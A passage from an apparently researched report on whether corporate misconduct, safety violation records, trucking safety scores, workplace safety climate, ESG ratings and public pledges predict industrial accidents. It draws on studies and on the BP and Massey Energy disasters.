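The pattern was different for violations. Fisman and Wang searched newspapers for reports of major safety violations at companies whose connections had changed. In years without deaths, the violation rate was zero while the companies were connected and 4.6% while they were not. In years with deaths, it was about 16% in both cases. This suggests that inspectors left connected companies alone until someone died. But the numbers are small, and a gap that large would appear about one time in nine even if connections made no difference.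 The same companies were also fined for pollution less often while connected, in 7% of company-years instead of 17%.

A change in the rules for officials provides better evidence that oversight mattered. Some provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" policies, which denied promotion to officials who missed safety targets. In provinces that did so during the study, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at others. Workplace deaths were falling anyway, and provinces did not adopt the policy at random. But if former mayors were just poor managers, giving officials a stronger reason to enforce the rules should not have helped their companies so much more than other companies.

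Fisman and Wang inferred that politically connected companies evaded the law from the pattern of deaths, reported violations and promotion rules. They did not show that any particular company had done so, and a political connection is not itself an offence. The result may differ in countries where inspectors are more independent of local politicians. Fisman and Wang cite a similar pattern in an Indian experiment by Bertrand and colleagues, in which some applicants for driving licences had a financial incentive to get one quickly. Those who had probably paid a bribe did poorly when the researchers later tested their driving.

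Collusion with regulators can depend on how government is organised, not just on a company's choice of executives. Jia and Nie studied how deaths in Chinese coal mines depended on the division of power between central and local government. They argue that this division affects collusion between local governments and state-owned mines, since officials can have reasons to favour economic growth over miners' safety. If so, the danger depends partly on who supervises the mine, and two mining companies with equally clean histories could carry different risks because one answers to officials who benefit from its output.

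### Which kinds of conduct are informative?

The regulator considering the chemical plant would benefit most from knowing whether the company has escaped safety oversight before. The Chinese death rates differ far more than the American injury rates do, and they fit the explanation that evasion leaves hazards in place. The comparison is rough, because the countries, industries and harms all differ. The evidence also supports concern about evading *safety* inspectors in particular, so the company's lie to another agency about pay should count for much less.

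Financial pressure is a weaker warning, and it probably becomes less useful over time. Cohn and Wardlaw found that debt clearly predicted injuries for two years, but the estimate for the third year was less certain. A regulator concerned about skipped maintenance would therefore learn more from a company's current finances than from an old accounting scandal. Raghunandan's finding about wage theft may also apply to maintenance, though none of these studies tested this. If it does, a company's record of other violations may help show how it will respond when money is tight.

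Fraud is stronger evidence of poor safety when the people who committed it also do the dangerous work or control its budget. When a head office has falsified its accounts, the case for expecting more accidents is mostly indirect. There is even less evidence on price-fixing and tax avoidance, because none of these researchers compared either with injuries or deaths. A licensing authority may have good reasons to refuse a company that fixed prices, but it could not cite this research as evidence that the company's plants are less safe.

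There is also little evidence on whether information about a company's wider conduct improves a forecast that already uses direct safety data, such as earlier safety violations. It is most likely to help where those data are unreliable. In the Chinese data, for example, connected companies had fewer reported violations in years without deaths, even though their workers were more likely to be killed.

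## Do past safety violations predict later accidents?

Past safety violations are the kind of misconduct most closely related to accidents, so how well they predict accidents is a benchmark for other kinds of misconduct. If a trucking company's history of faulty brakes only modestly predicts its crashes, a history of tax evasion is unlikely to predict them better.

American trucking offers an unusually large test because roadside inspectors record what they find and police report crashes. A federal agency turns these records into safety scores. In February 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014) that the scores were unreliable for most companies. Two days later the agency that produces the scores released *The Carrier Safety Measurement System (CSMS) Effectiveness Test* (2014), in which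 the Volpe Center, a government research centre, concluded that they worked. The figures in the two reports are nearly the same, even though their conclusions appeared to contradict each other.

### How roadside inspections become a score

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees more than 500,000 companies that operate commercial trucks and buses, but it carried out about 20,000 investigations in 2012, so it has to choose which companies to investigate. Since December 2010 it has used the Safety Measurement System, which scores companies every month on their inspections and crashes over the previous two years.

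FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) sorts violations into six categories, such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance, and counts past crashes in a seventh. Each violation has a severity weight from 1 (such as illegal parking) to 10 (such as reckless driving). Recent violations count for more than old ones.

The agency adds up a company's weighted violations in a category and divides by the company's exposure, meaning its opportunities to be caught. For worn brakes or excessive driving hours, exposure is the number of inspections. Speeding usually prompts the inspection in the first place, so for unsafe driving the agency uses the size of the fleet, adjusted for mileage:

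rate = sum of (severity weight × time weight) ÷ (vehicles × mileage adjustment)

It then ranks each company against others with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes, on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is worst. It flags an ordinary freight company that reaches 65 for unsafe driving, driving hours or crashes, or 80 in the other categories. Bus companies face stricter limits, since their crashes can hurt more people. A flagged company may get a warning letter or an investigation.

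In 2014 the agency also called a company "high risk" if it had passed the limit in at least four categories, or if it had scored 85 or more for unsafe driving, driving hours or crashes and passed the limit in one other category.

### GAO's objection: too little data

GAO rebuilt the scores for about 315,000 companies from inspections between December 2007 and December 2009, then counted their crashes over the next 18 months. It also tested each rule separately. For 593 of the roughly 750 rules, fewer than 1% of companies had a violation. Violations of only 13 rules were linked to crashes in at least half of GAO's tests, and violations of only two were linked to crashes in all of them.

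The other rules may still be useful. A rare steering defect may make a truck very dangerous, but the data can't show this if only a few hundred companies ever have the defect and most companies have no crash in 18 months anyway. GAO argued that the agency had given hundreds of violations precise weights without being able to check most of them against individual companies' crashes.

The companies are also small. About two-thirds had fewer than four vehicles, and 40% had only one. Suppose an ordinary company has a violation in one of every five inspections on average. It has about a 6% chance of violations in at least three of its next five inspections, which would make it look as if it broke the rules most of the time. Over 100 inspections, the chance of violations in most of them is practically zero. With hundreds of thousands of small companies, chance alone will make many look terrible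 and others look good.

The agency tried to prevent this by scoring only companies with a minimum amount of data, but GAO thought the minimum was too low. For example, a company with one truck and two inspections that found unsafe driving had no public score. A third, even for a minor violation, would probably put it over the limit. Nearly all the one-truck companies that received a score for unsafe driving were over the limit. Meanwhile, 72% of companies had no score in any category.

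A company's score also depends partly on its routes, because inspectors in some states cite certain violations more often than inspectors elsewhere. Companies report their own fleet size and mileage, and more than half had not reported their mileage.

### Volpe's answer: flagged companies crash more

The Volpe Center applied the same scoring method to past data on 278,318 companies. The 43,042 flagged companies later had 4.82 crashes per 100 vehicles, 79% more than the 2.69 among the others. The smaller high-risk group had 7.33, more than twice the average of 3.43. People sometimes confuse these two results. For instance, FleetOwner's *Volpe cites “solid evidence” of SMS effectiveness* (2014) reported that all flagged companies had more than double the average crash rate.

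Some categories predicted crashes much better than others.

| Reason for flag | Later crashes per 100 vehicles | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving | 6.62 | 93% higher |
| Past crashes | 6.34 | 85% higher |
| Driving hours | 6.26 | 83% higher |
| Vehicle maintenance | 5.65 | 65% higher |
| Drugs and alcohol | 4.61 | 34% higher |
| Hazardous materials | 4.49 | 31% higher |
| Driver fitness | 3.11 | 9% lower |

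Unsafe driving violations predicted crashes at least as well as past crashes did. This makes sense if violations and crashes reflect the same habits, because drivers speed far more often than they crash, which gives the agency more data. Driver fitness violations, which concern licences, medical certificates and personnel files, did not help predict crashes across the whole industry, but they did among companies that haul other firms' freight in tractor-trailers.

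Even among one industry's safety rules, a violation is a useful warning only if it is closely related to the accident. Counting a company's violations treats a missing certificate the same as a speeding truck, while adding up its fines weights them by the size of the penalty. Totals that include penalties for everything from wage theft to pollution combine violations that are even less alike.

The 79% difference may overstate the effect of bad conduct. Volpe counted crashes per vehicle rather than per mile, and trucks that drive more miles have more chances both to crash and to be inspected. According to FleetOwner, the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, objected that many of the unflagged companies had little or no data. But the crash rate rose steadily with the number of categories in which a company was flagged, from 2.69 for none to 7.17 for five or more. And among companies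 with five or fewer vehicles, the flagged ones had a crash rate 137% higher than the rest, so fleet size cannot explain the result.

### Why most of the high-risk companies never crashed

GAO also found a higher crash rate in its high-risk group, where 7,201 companies had 8.38 crashes per 100 vehicles, about two and a half times the average in its data. But only 39% of these companies had any crash in the 18 months.

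Both results follow from the size of the fleets. If a company has *n* vehicles, each with an average of *r* crashes over the period, and crashes happen independently, the chance that the company has at least one is

1 − e^(−*rn*)

With GAO's crash rates, this gives the following chances.

| Vehicles | Company with the average crash rate | Company with the high-risk crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 8% |
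| 5 | 16% | 34% |
| 20 | 49% | 81% |

A one-truck company in the high-risk group is more than twice as likely to crash as an ordinary one-truck company, but it still has a 92% chance of not crashing. An ordinary company with 20 trucks is about six times as likely to have a crash as a high-risk company with one. In Volpe's own figures, flagged companies with five or fewer vehicles also had more than double the crash rate of similar unflagged companies. But there were 24,647 of these flagged companies and they had 4,336 crashes between them, so at least 82% had none.

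GAO tried an alternative that scored only companies with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category. It identified 6,007 high-risk companies, and 67% of them crashed, compared with 39% of those on the agency's list. The companies on GAO's list were about as dangerous per vehicle but larger, and larger companies are more likely to have at least one crash. Their crash rate was 8.25 per 100 vehicles, slightly lower than the rate for the agency's list. Dividing the crashes by the crash rates shows that they had an average of about 46 vehicles, compared with 21 for companies on the agency's list.

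GAO's list is better for an agency that can investigate 6,000 companies, because the companies on it accounted for 19% of all crashes, compared with 10.5% for the agency's own list. It offers less to a licensing authority that wants to know whether a company is careless for its size. The authority could trust each company's score more, but the companies on GAO's list did not have a much higher crash rate than those on the agency's.

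Neither list is precise enough to justify refusing licences. If the agency had shut down every company on its high-risk list, it would have closed more than 4,000 businesses that had no crash in the next 18 months, while almost 90% of crashes involved companies that were not on the list. The list already drew on two years of direct safety data, including some on past crashes. Evidence about wider conduct would have to add a great deal to such data before it could justify refusing a licence on its own.

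FMCSA (2015) accepted the limitation, stating that the system was "not designed nor intended to predict an individual company's crashes" and that its evidence concerned groups of companies. GAO found that the Defense Department nonetheless considered individual carriers' scores when choosing who would transport hazardous munitions, and industry groups told GAO that insurers also used the scores to judge individual companies. FMCSA had also planned to use the same data in its fitness test.

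### The scores in 2026

In 2015 Congress made the agency remove freight companies' rankings from its public website, though bus companies' rankings are still there. The agency later considered item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a hidden quality from many separate results. It rejected the method, although the National Academy of Sciences had recommended it, according to *FMCSA Nixes IRT in Proposed Changes in Identifying Unsafe Motor Carriers* (Lockridge, 2023).

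FMCSA chose a simpler revision instead. Its *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) combines 959 violations into 116 groups and replaces the ten severity weights with two. It also moves drug and alcohol violations into the unsafe driving category, because they were too rare to predict crashes well on their own. These changes address part of GAO's criticism, since inspectors can record one fault under several codes and the old weights were more precise than the evidence supported.

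The new method predicts crashes only slightly better than the old one. In the agency's test, companies flagged by the new method had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, 55% above the national average of 5.00. The agency reports that this rate is 10% higher than the old method's, which puts the old method at about 41% above average, the same as in Volpe's test ten years earlier. A better formula may not improve predictions much further if it uses the same inspection data.

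The new method was still not in use in mid-2026, when the agency's official guide described the seven old categories and the weights from 1 to 10. In FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026*, Sue Lawless, the agency's former chief safety officer, said that the agency should go ahead with the new system that year. The agency has meanwhile revised the process companies use to correct their records. By October 2026 every state had adopted the revised process, which sets new deadlines and requires officials to explain in detail why they refuse a correction, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide* (2026). This could help small companies most, because one mistaken violation can decide their score.

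### How enforcement changes the later record

When a regulator acts on a forecast, it can make the forecast look wrong. Suppose the agency flags a company, investigates it and makes it replace its worn brakes, and the company then has no crash. A researcher would count the flag as a false alarm, even though it may have prevented a crash. The 2014 tests mostly avoided this problem by applying the scores to inspections from before the system existed, although the agency was already investigating companies under an older system. The problem would be harder to avoid in a test on today's companies.

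Enforcement can also add to detection bias, because inspectors who return to a company over its past violations will probably find more. Dividing violations by inspections, as the trucking system does in most categories, removes some of this bias, but a count of fines includes all of it.

Companies also change their behaviour after being caught, but they don't always become more careful overall. Fan and colleagues studied 2,965 listed manufacturers and found that after a violation, companies were less likely to repeat the same breach but committed more breaches of other kinds. Managers may have neglected other problems while fixing the one the inspector named, or inspectors may have returned and looked more widely. A regulator that checked only for repeat offences would wrongly conclude that these companies had reformed.

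The outcome in that study was further violations, and a factory can be cited for many of those without anyone being hurt. For this reason, research on 9,004 establishments between 2016 and 2020 treated violations and accidents as different measures. Unlike a cited violation, an accident can happen at a factory that no inspector has visited for years.

Mining has better records because federal law requires at least four full inspections a year at every underground mine and two at every surface mine, so the number of citations depends less on which mines inspectors choose to visit. Operators can still hide hazards, as the coal company Massey Energy did. Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014) compared citations with injuries at American mines between 2003 and 2010. Instead of adding the citations up, they treated each one as a sign of weakness in some part of the mine's safety management. The trucking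 results suggest this is sensible, since a total can conceal the few kinds of violation that matter.

The evidence is thinner for explosions and toxic releases. Kluin and colleagues tracked violations by Dutch chemical companies over several years and found that a small group of persistent offenders committed a disproportionate share. This supports the view that bad compliance can be a lasting trait of a company. It is much harder to show that persistent offenders also have more major accidents. If 100 plants are persistent offenders and an ordinary plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, the 100 plants would have about one accident over ten years if they were no more dangerous than others, and about two if they were twice as dangerous. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Trucking researchers could detect a doubling because they had more than 100,000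 crashes to study.

Forecasts too weak to justify refusing a licence can still help regulators choose whom to inspect. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied a programme in which the US workplace safety agency listed workplaces with high injury rates and inspected some of them at random, which let the researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones. Inspections reduced serious injuries by about 9% over the following five years. A reduction of that size would not make a strong forecast look weak. If flagged workplaces had twice the normal injury rate, inspecting all of them would lower it only to about 1.8 times the normal rate.

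Johnson, Levine and Toffel then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries the agency could have prevented by choosing different workplaces to inspect. It could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would help most, and nearly that many by inspecting those with the most predicted injuries. Mistakenly inspecting a safe business takes a few days of an inspector's time and causes some disruption, but it does less harm than a mistaken refusal, which can close the business. A record of past violations can therefore be a good enough basis for deciding where inspectors go first, even when most of the companies they visit would never have had an accident.

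## Do workplace culture, ethics ratings and public pledges predict safety?

Employees are at a factory every day, while an inspector may spend only a few days a year there, so employees' opinions of it could reveal dangers that don't appear in any violation record. Regulators and investors can also look at how executives talk about the company's values, how rating agencies score it, and what it has promised in public. But the people who write those promises may never have seen the machinery, and they have more to gain than employees do from making the company look good.

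### What employees say about safety

Safety climate is employees' shared view of how much their organisation values safety in practice. Researchers measure it with surveys, which might ask whether managers correct hazards promptly, and usually average the answers for each team or site. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 90 studies. The correlation between climate and accidents or injuries was −0.14 for individual employees' answers and −0.39 for group averages, with the minus sign meaning that better climates go with fewer injuries. If half of all groups have a poor climate and half have a high accident rate, a correlation of −0.39 means that about 70% of the groups with a poor climate have a high accident rate, compared with 30% of the rest.

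Most of those studies measured climate and accidents at the same time, so the injuries they recorded had already happened. If a machine crushes a worker's hand in March and her colleagues are surveyed in June, they may say that managers neglect safety. The study would then link a poor climate to injuries, but the injury may have caused the opinion. The same colleagues might have reported no problem in February.

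In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) therefore separated studies by timing. For groups, the correlation between safety climate and injuries was −0.29 when the injuries came first and −0.24 when the survey did. Only the second figure measures how well climate predicts later injuries. In the same illustration, it means that 62% of groups with a poor climate would later have a high injury rate, compared with 38% of the others. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found a stronger correlation when the survey came first, but it mixed individual and group answers.

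The forecast figure comes from 11 results covering 448 groups, and the results varied so much that climate may not predict injuries at all in some workplaces. Forecasts were also weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period. Survey results can go out of date when a company changes its managers or equipment, or when the climate changes.

Even a survey taken before the injuries it is meant to predict may only reflect earlier injuries. Suppose injury rates in one year and the next have a correlation of 0.6, and past injuries have a correlation of −0.29 with safety climate, as Beus and colleagues found. Climate would then have a correlation of about −0.17 (−0.29 × 0.6) with later injuries, even if it added no information beyond the injury record. That is most of the pooled correlation of −0.24 between climate and later injuries, which does not adjust for earlier injuries.

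*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reviewed three studies that followed workplaces over time, with mixed results. At a manufacturer, safety climate predicted teams' minor injuries over five months. Among 13 offshore oil and gas installations, those with a better safety climate had fewer accidents, but the link could have been due to chance. In a five-year study, safety climate did not predict the next year's accidents, though employees' own safety behaviour did.

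### The injuries that never reach the log

Research on safety climate depends on accurate injury counts. Beus and colleagues cite a GAO audit suggesting that employees may leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. Climate itself seems to affect how many injuries go unrecorded. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction companies with medical records. Companies with a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in their logs, while those with a good climate left out 47%.

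Suppose two such companies each have 100 recordable injuries. The one with the poor climate records 19 and the other records 53, so the one with the poor climate looks almost three times as safe. It would need about 280 injuries to record as many as the other.

This should make climate look like a weaker predictor than it is when researchers rely on employers' logs. But Christian and colleagues found a stronger link between group climate and injuries in official or medical records (−0.42) than in employees' own reports (−0.21). The comparison is weak because only two small studies of groups used employees' own reports.

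### Fires, leaks and reactors

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) studied process safety at a multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals, whereas most research on safety climate counts accidents such as cuts and falls. A total of 7,728 employees at 62 sites answered 12 questions in 2007, and the researchers compared each site's average answers with its leaks, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after.

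Answers to two questions predicted some later incidents. Sites where employees agreed that "we do a good job of routine housekeeping" had fewer minor fires and explosions (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer moderate environmental releases (−0.42). Sites where employees said that managers promptly corrected health and safety problems also had fewer of both. Answers to two questions that sound more relevant, about operators' power to shut equipment down and managers' attention to process safety in audits, did not predict any incidents. Payne and colleagues suggest that ordinary workers can easily see whether a site is tidy but may not know whether the processing equipment is well maintained.

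These results call for some caution because only five of the 144 correlations with later incidents were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. The 144 correlations covered every combination of 12 questions, three kinds of incident and four levels of severity. All five significant results came from the same two questions, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but confirming them would require data from another company. Housekeeping did not predict the more serious fires, and the worst incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 of property damage, were too rare to analyse.

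Reactor accidents are rarer still, so Morrow and colleagues used milder signs of trouble at American nuclear plants, such as unplanned shutdowns, inspection findings and complaints to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They surveyed 2,876 people at 63 sites and compared the results with each site's record at the time and a year later. Sites with better survey scores did better on several of these measures.

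Some of the measures are themselves close to opinions about culture. Staff who distrust their managers may give low scores in a survey and also complain to the NRC, so a link between the two is little evidence about the reactor. Unplanned shutdowns are a more independent test. The NRC itself looks for signs of a weak safety culture. It took steps to help its inspectors detect one after the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found in 2002 to have deteriorated, according to its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*.

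### Anonymous reviews

Researchers can study employees' online reviews without the employer's cooperation, which they need for surveys. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, analysed anonymous reviews of employers on the website Glassdoor. They first identified words that were more common in reviews of companies that later committed violations than in reviews of similar companies that did not. According to Good Jobs First, whose Violation Tracker data they used, these words included "favoritism", "harass", "hostile" and "strict". They then used the words to forecast violations in data they had not used to choose them.

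The reviews improved the forecast even after Campbell and Shang accounted for company size, industry risk, press coverage and earlier violations. They were especially useful for longer-term forecasts about companies with little history of misconduct, whose records are least useful to regulators. But Campbell and Shang predicted violations of all kinds rather than accidents.

The value of employee reviews also depends on who writes them. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* found that employees' ratings of their companies fell while financial misconduct was still secret. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those more likely to be managers, and those in the same state as the headquarters. These employees are the most likely to know about false accounts, but a regulator concerned about a corroded pipe would learn more from the maintenance crew.

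### What executives say and how agencies rate them

Researchers have used machine learning to score the culture of listed companies from their executives' answers to financial analysts' questions on earnings calls. The software builds lists of words associated with innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, and a company scores higher the more often its executives use them.

In 16,242 yearly records of American companies from 2002 to 2018, companies with higher scores had fewer fines for offences against employees, including safety offences. Authorities fined companies in 16% of company-years. A company one standard deviation above the average score (higher than roughly five in six companies) would be fined in about 13%. In separate data on workplaces in hazardous industries, the same difference in score was associated with about one fewer injury or illness a year per 100 full-time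 workers. That is a large difference, since Caskey and Ozel found only about four injuries per 100 workers at the companies they studied.

It is much less clear what the score measures. Innovation makes up more than a third of the average score and integrity less than a tenth. When the researchers split the score, talk of innovation and quality was linked to fewer fines, but talk of integrity, respect and teamwork had no clear link. Perhaps innovative companies buy safer machines, or perhaps they employ more people at desks, even compared with others in the same industry. Cooperative language was linked to fewer fines in a different score, based on the wording of annual reports, so the result depends on which documents are analysed.

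The researchers also compared each company's score with its fines in the *same* year, so they didn't test whether the score predicts later fines. After a fatal accident, analysts will ask about it, and executives will have less time to talk about innovation. The accident would then lower the culture score, just as an injury can lower staff survey results.

Rating agencies often combine a company's good and bad conduct into one environmental, social and governance (ESG) score. *Corporate responsibility and corporate misbehavior* (Reitmaier, Schultze and Vollmer, 2024) argues that this hides what matters most, because cutting carbon emissions does not make up for using child labour. A company could improve its overall score while behaving worse, which is a problem for anyone using the score to forecast a particular harm, such as an explosion or a data breach.

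Other scores, such as Bloomberg's ESG disclosure score, measure how much a company reveals, so a company could earn a high score by publishing detailed figures about its own pollution. Even scores that cover only misbehaviour can differ widely. Reitmaier and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 between their own count, based on critical media reports, and a commercial score for ESG controversies.

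### Promises to behave well

Reitmaier and colleagues then tested whether companies that publicly say they are responsible behave better afterwards. They studied the Fortune Global 500, the world's largest companies by revenue, mainly between 2003 and 2013. Companies that voluntarily published social responsibility reports had more misbehaviour both before and after publication, and their misbehaviour was more serious. The researchers conclude that companies mostly use such reports to repair their image.

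They found a similar pattern after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Many clothing companies signed an accord promising better working conditions. The signatories misbehaved more than clothing companies that did not sign, both before and after 2013, and their misbehaviour increased after signing.

Detection bias could explain part of this. Journalists and campaigners may watch a company more closely after it makes a promise, and famous brands are more likely both to sign and to appear in the news. The researchers also counted all kinds of misbehaviour, including corruption and pollution, so their results do not show that the accord failed to make Bangladeshi factories safer. An earlier study by Christensen found that companies faced fewer lawsuits over social responsibility after they published responsibility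 reports. Reitmaier and colleagues reply that a better image may deter lawsuits without any change in behaviour. Neither result gives a regulator much reason to treat a responsibility report as evidence of safety.

Members of Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry's trade association, must follow codes on production safety and pollution prevention. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. They argued that an industry has difficulty regulating itself when it does not punish companies that ignore the rules. But a later analysis of 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or by about three a year per 100 plants.

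The results differ partly because the studies used different methods. King and Lenox compared the progress of members and non-members, which can understate the programme's benefit if companies with harder problems are more likely to join. The accident researchers tried to avoid this by looking for something that pushed companies to join but had no other effect on accidents. They chose pressure from regulators to reduce pollution. If companies under more pressure were more likely to join and also had fewer accidents, the researchers' method treats the programme as the cause. But that pressure might also lead a company to replace its leaking tanks, which would prevent accidents whether or not it joined.

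The size of the benefit is therefore doubtful. When the same researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of their main estimate. Using their main method, they also estimated a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants in process safety accidents and accidents involving breaches of the codes, almost twice the reduction in accidents of all kinds. Both estimates could be true of the same plants only if other accidents had increased.

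The two studies also measured different harms. When the accident researchers studied pollution, they estimated that membership had *increased* toxic releases by about 16%, which is closer to King and Lenox's view. Perhaps members followed the safety codes more faithfully because an explosion damages a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the plant's neighbours.

Even if a programme reduces accidents, membership may be a poor guide to which companies are safe. Suppose the companies that join would otherwise have six accidents a year per 100 plants, while the others have three. If the programme halves members' accidents, both groups will have three, so a regulator who uses membership to pick out safer companies will do no better than chance.

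### Which source deserves the most weight?

Employees' answers deserve the most weight, provided that a regulator asks people who work near the hazard about things they can see. Their answers have modestly predicted some later injuries and process incidents, and employee reviews can add useful information to a company's violation record. Executives' language and ethics ratings deserve much less weight because they may reflect the type of business or how much it publishes, and a general promise to be responsible deserves almost none.

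A pledge is more useful if outsiders can check whether the company keeps it. If a chemical company agrees to report every leak publicly and let independent inspectors confirm the figures, the regulator gains a new source of evidence, whatever the company's motives. The same applies to an AI company's safety pledge.

Staff surveys are most useful alongside the injury log. Probst's results suggest that inspectors should prioritise sites with a poor climate and very few recorded injuries, because their logs may be incomplete. But a survey may become unreliable once a licence depends on it. Managers would have a reason to coach their staff, and employees might answer favourably for fear of losing their jobs if the plant closed. Regulators could reduce this problem by having an outside body collect the answers confidentially and by using them only to choose where to inspect.

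## What do the histories of companies behind industrial disasters show?

Explosions and plane crashes are too rare to study the way researchers study truck crashes, but investigators examine them in far more detail. They can read a company's emails, interview its staff and work out what managers knew and when. A regulator deciding on a licence also needs to know what outsiders could have discovered before the accident. The histories of BP, Massey Energy and Boeing differ on this point.

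### BP

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, while faulty instruments failed to show the rising level. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how the tower overflowed into a 1950s venting system, which sent a geyser of liquid into the air. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent.

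BP's managers had received warnings for three years before the explosion. A 2002 study, which executives in London saw, counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". A follow-up study attributed these problems to a decade of falling maintenance spending, most of it under Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999. BP then set a target of cutting costs by a further 25%. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and said they had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

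The injury rate suggested the opposite. Two days after that plan, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever. Senior executives had considered intervening but did not, because injuries had fallen. The refinery's bonus scheme gave costs five times as much weight as safety, which it measured only by recorded injuries.

Outsiders knew much less. They could have learned that 23 workers had died at the site in 30 years, but the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had inspected mainly in response to deaths and had not recognised the danger of an explosion. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations of the most serious kind. The explosion also prompted visits by environmental inspectors, who found violations too, according to the Department of Justice. Much of BP's official record at Texas City therefore resulted from the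 disaster and could not have been used to predict it.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker and known as the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries, not just Texas City. It found that each had its own process safety culture. Staff and managers at Cherry Point, in Washington state, trusted one another and spoke openly, while those at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not. But the panel found some complacency about serious risks at every refinery, and BP had failed to apply the lessons of accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. A regulator who knew only that BP owned a refinery would have had reason to expect this complacency, but would have missed the large differences between sites.

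Texas City had two more serious incidents within a few months of the explosion, including a pipe failure that caused a reported $30 million in damage, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. In March 2006, a corroded BP pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil, the largest spill ever on the North Slope, and another line leaked about 1,000 gallons in August. The Department of Justice's *British Petroleum to Pay More Than $370 Million* (2007) reports that investigators found about six inches of sediment in a 34-inch pipe, where acid-producing bacteria could thrive. BP should have sent cleaning and inspection devices through the line. As at Texas City, the company had neglected ageing equipment, and a regulator could have known about the explosion before the Alaska leaks.

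BP's best-known dishonesty in these years was in propane trading. In February 2004, traders at a BP subsidiary bought more propane than the market had available and sold some of it at an inflated price, which cost other companies about $53 million. One trader pleaded guilty in June 2006, after the Texas City explosion and the larger Alaska spill. In October 2007, BP agreed to pay about $373 million in total to settle the cases over the explosion, the leaks and the propane trading. Federal courts later threw out the charges against four other traders.

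On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. By then a forecaster had plenty of direct evidence about BP's safety, and the propane case added little to it. Six months earlier, OSHA had proposed fining BP about $87 million, mostly for not fixing hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix after the explosion there. BP shared responsibility for the blowout with Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton, which supplied the cement for the well. The presidential commission that investigated found serious mistakes by all three companies. Executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig that day, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

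BP later pleaded guilty to manslaughter and to obstructing Congress by understating how fast the oil was leaking, and the US government suspended it from new contracts. That lie is good evidence about BP's honesty, but nobody could have used it to predict the blowout because BP told it afterward.

### Massey Energy

Massey, a coal company based in Virginia, had a much worse public record before its largest disaster.

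- **October 2000:** About 300 million gallons of coal waste escaped from a Massey subsidiary's reservoir in Kentucky and polluted rivers.
- **October 2005:** The chief executive, Don Blankenship, sent a memo telling managers of underground mines to ignore requests to do anything except "run coal". His examples of what to ignore included building overcasts, which are structures that help to ventilate a mine.
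- **January 2006:** A fire at the Aracoma mine in West Virginia killed two miners. The Massey subsidiary that ran it later pleaded guilty to criminal safety violations.
- **January 2008:** Massey agreed to pay $20 million over thousands of alleged water-pollution violations.
- **2009:** Inspectors issued 48 orders withdrawing miners from parts of the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia because of repeated serious violations.
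- **April 5, 2010:** An explosion at Upper Big Branch killed 29 miners.

The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) reported in December 2011 that a small methane fire had ignited coal dust, which the company should have made harmless by covering it with crushed limestone. Massey instead blamed a sudden inflow of natural gas. MSHA also found that staff had warned crews underground when inspectors arrived, giving them time to hide or correct problems. Managers had recorded some hazards in a private book but left them out of the one inspectors read.

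The head of another group of Massey mines later admitted to giving similar warnings, so the practice wasn't confined to Upper Big Branch. In 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of making false statements to investors about safety.

This is strong evidence that evading inspectors can contribute to a disaster, because inspectors could have ordered Massey to remove any dust they knew about. But the full extent of the evasion came out only after the explosion. The best advance warning was the mine's own safety record. MSHA calculated that Upper Big Branch had received withdrawal orders of this kind at nearly 19 times the national rate. The agency had a system for identifying mines with a pattern of violations, but a computer error left Upper Big Branch off its list in 2009.

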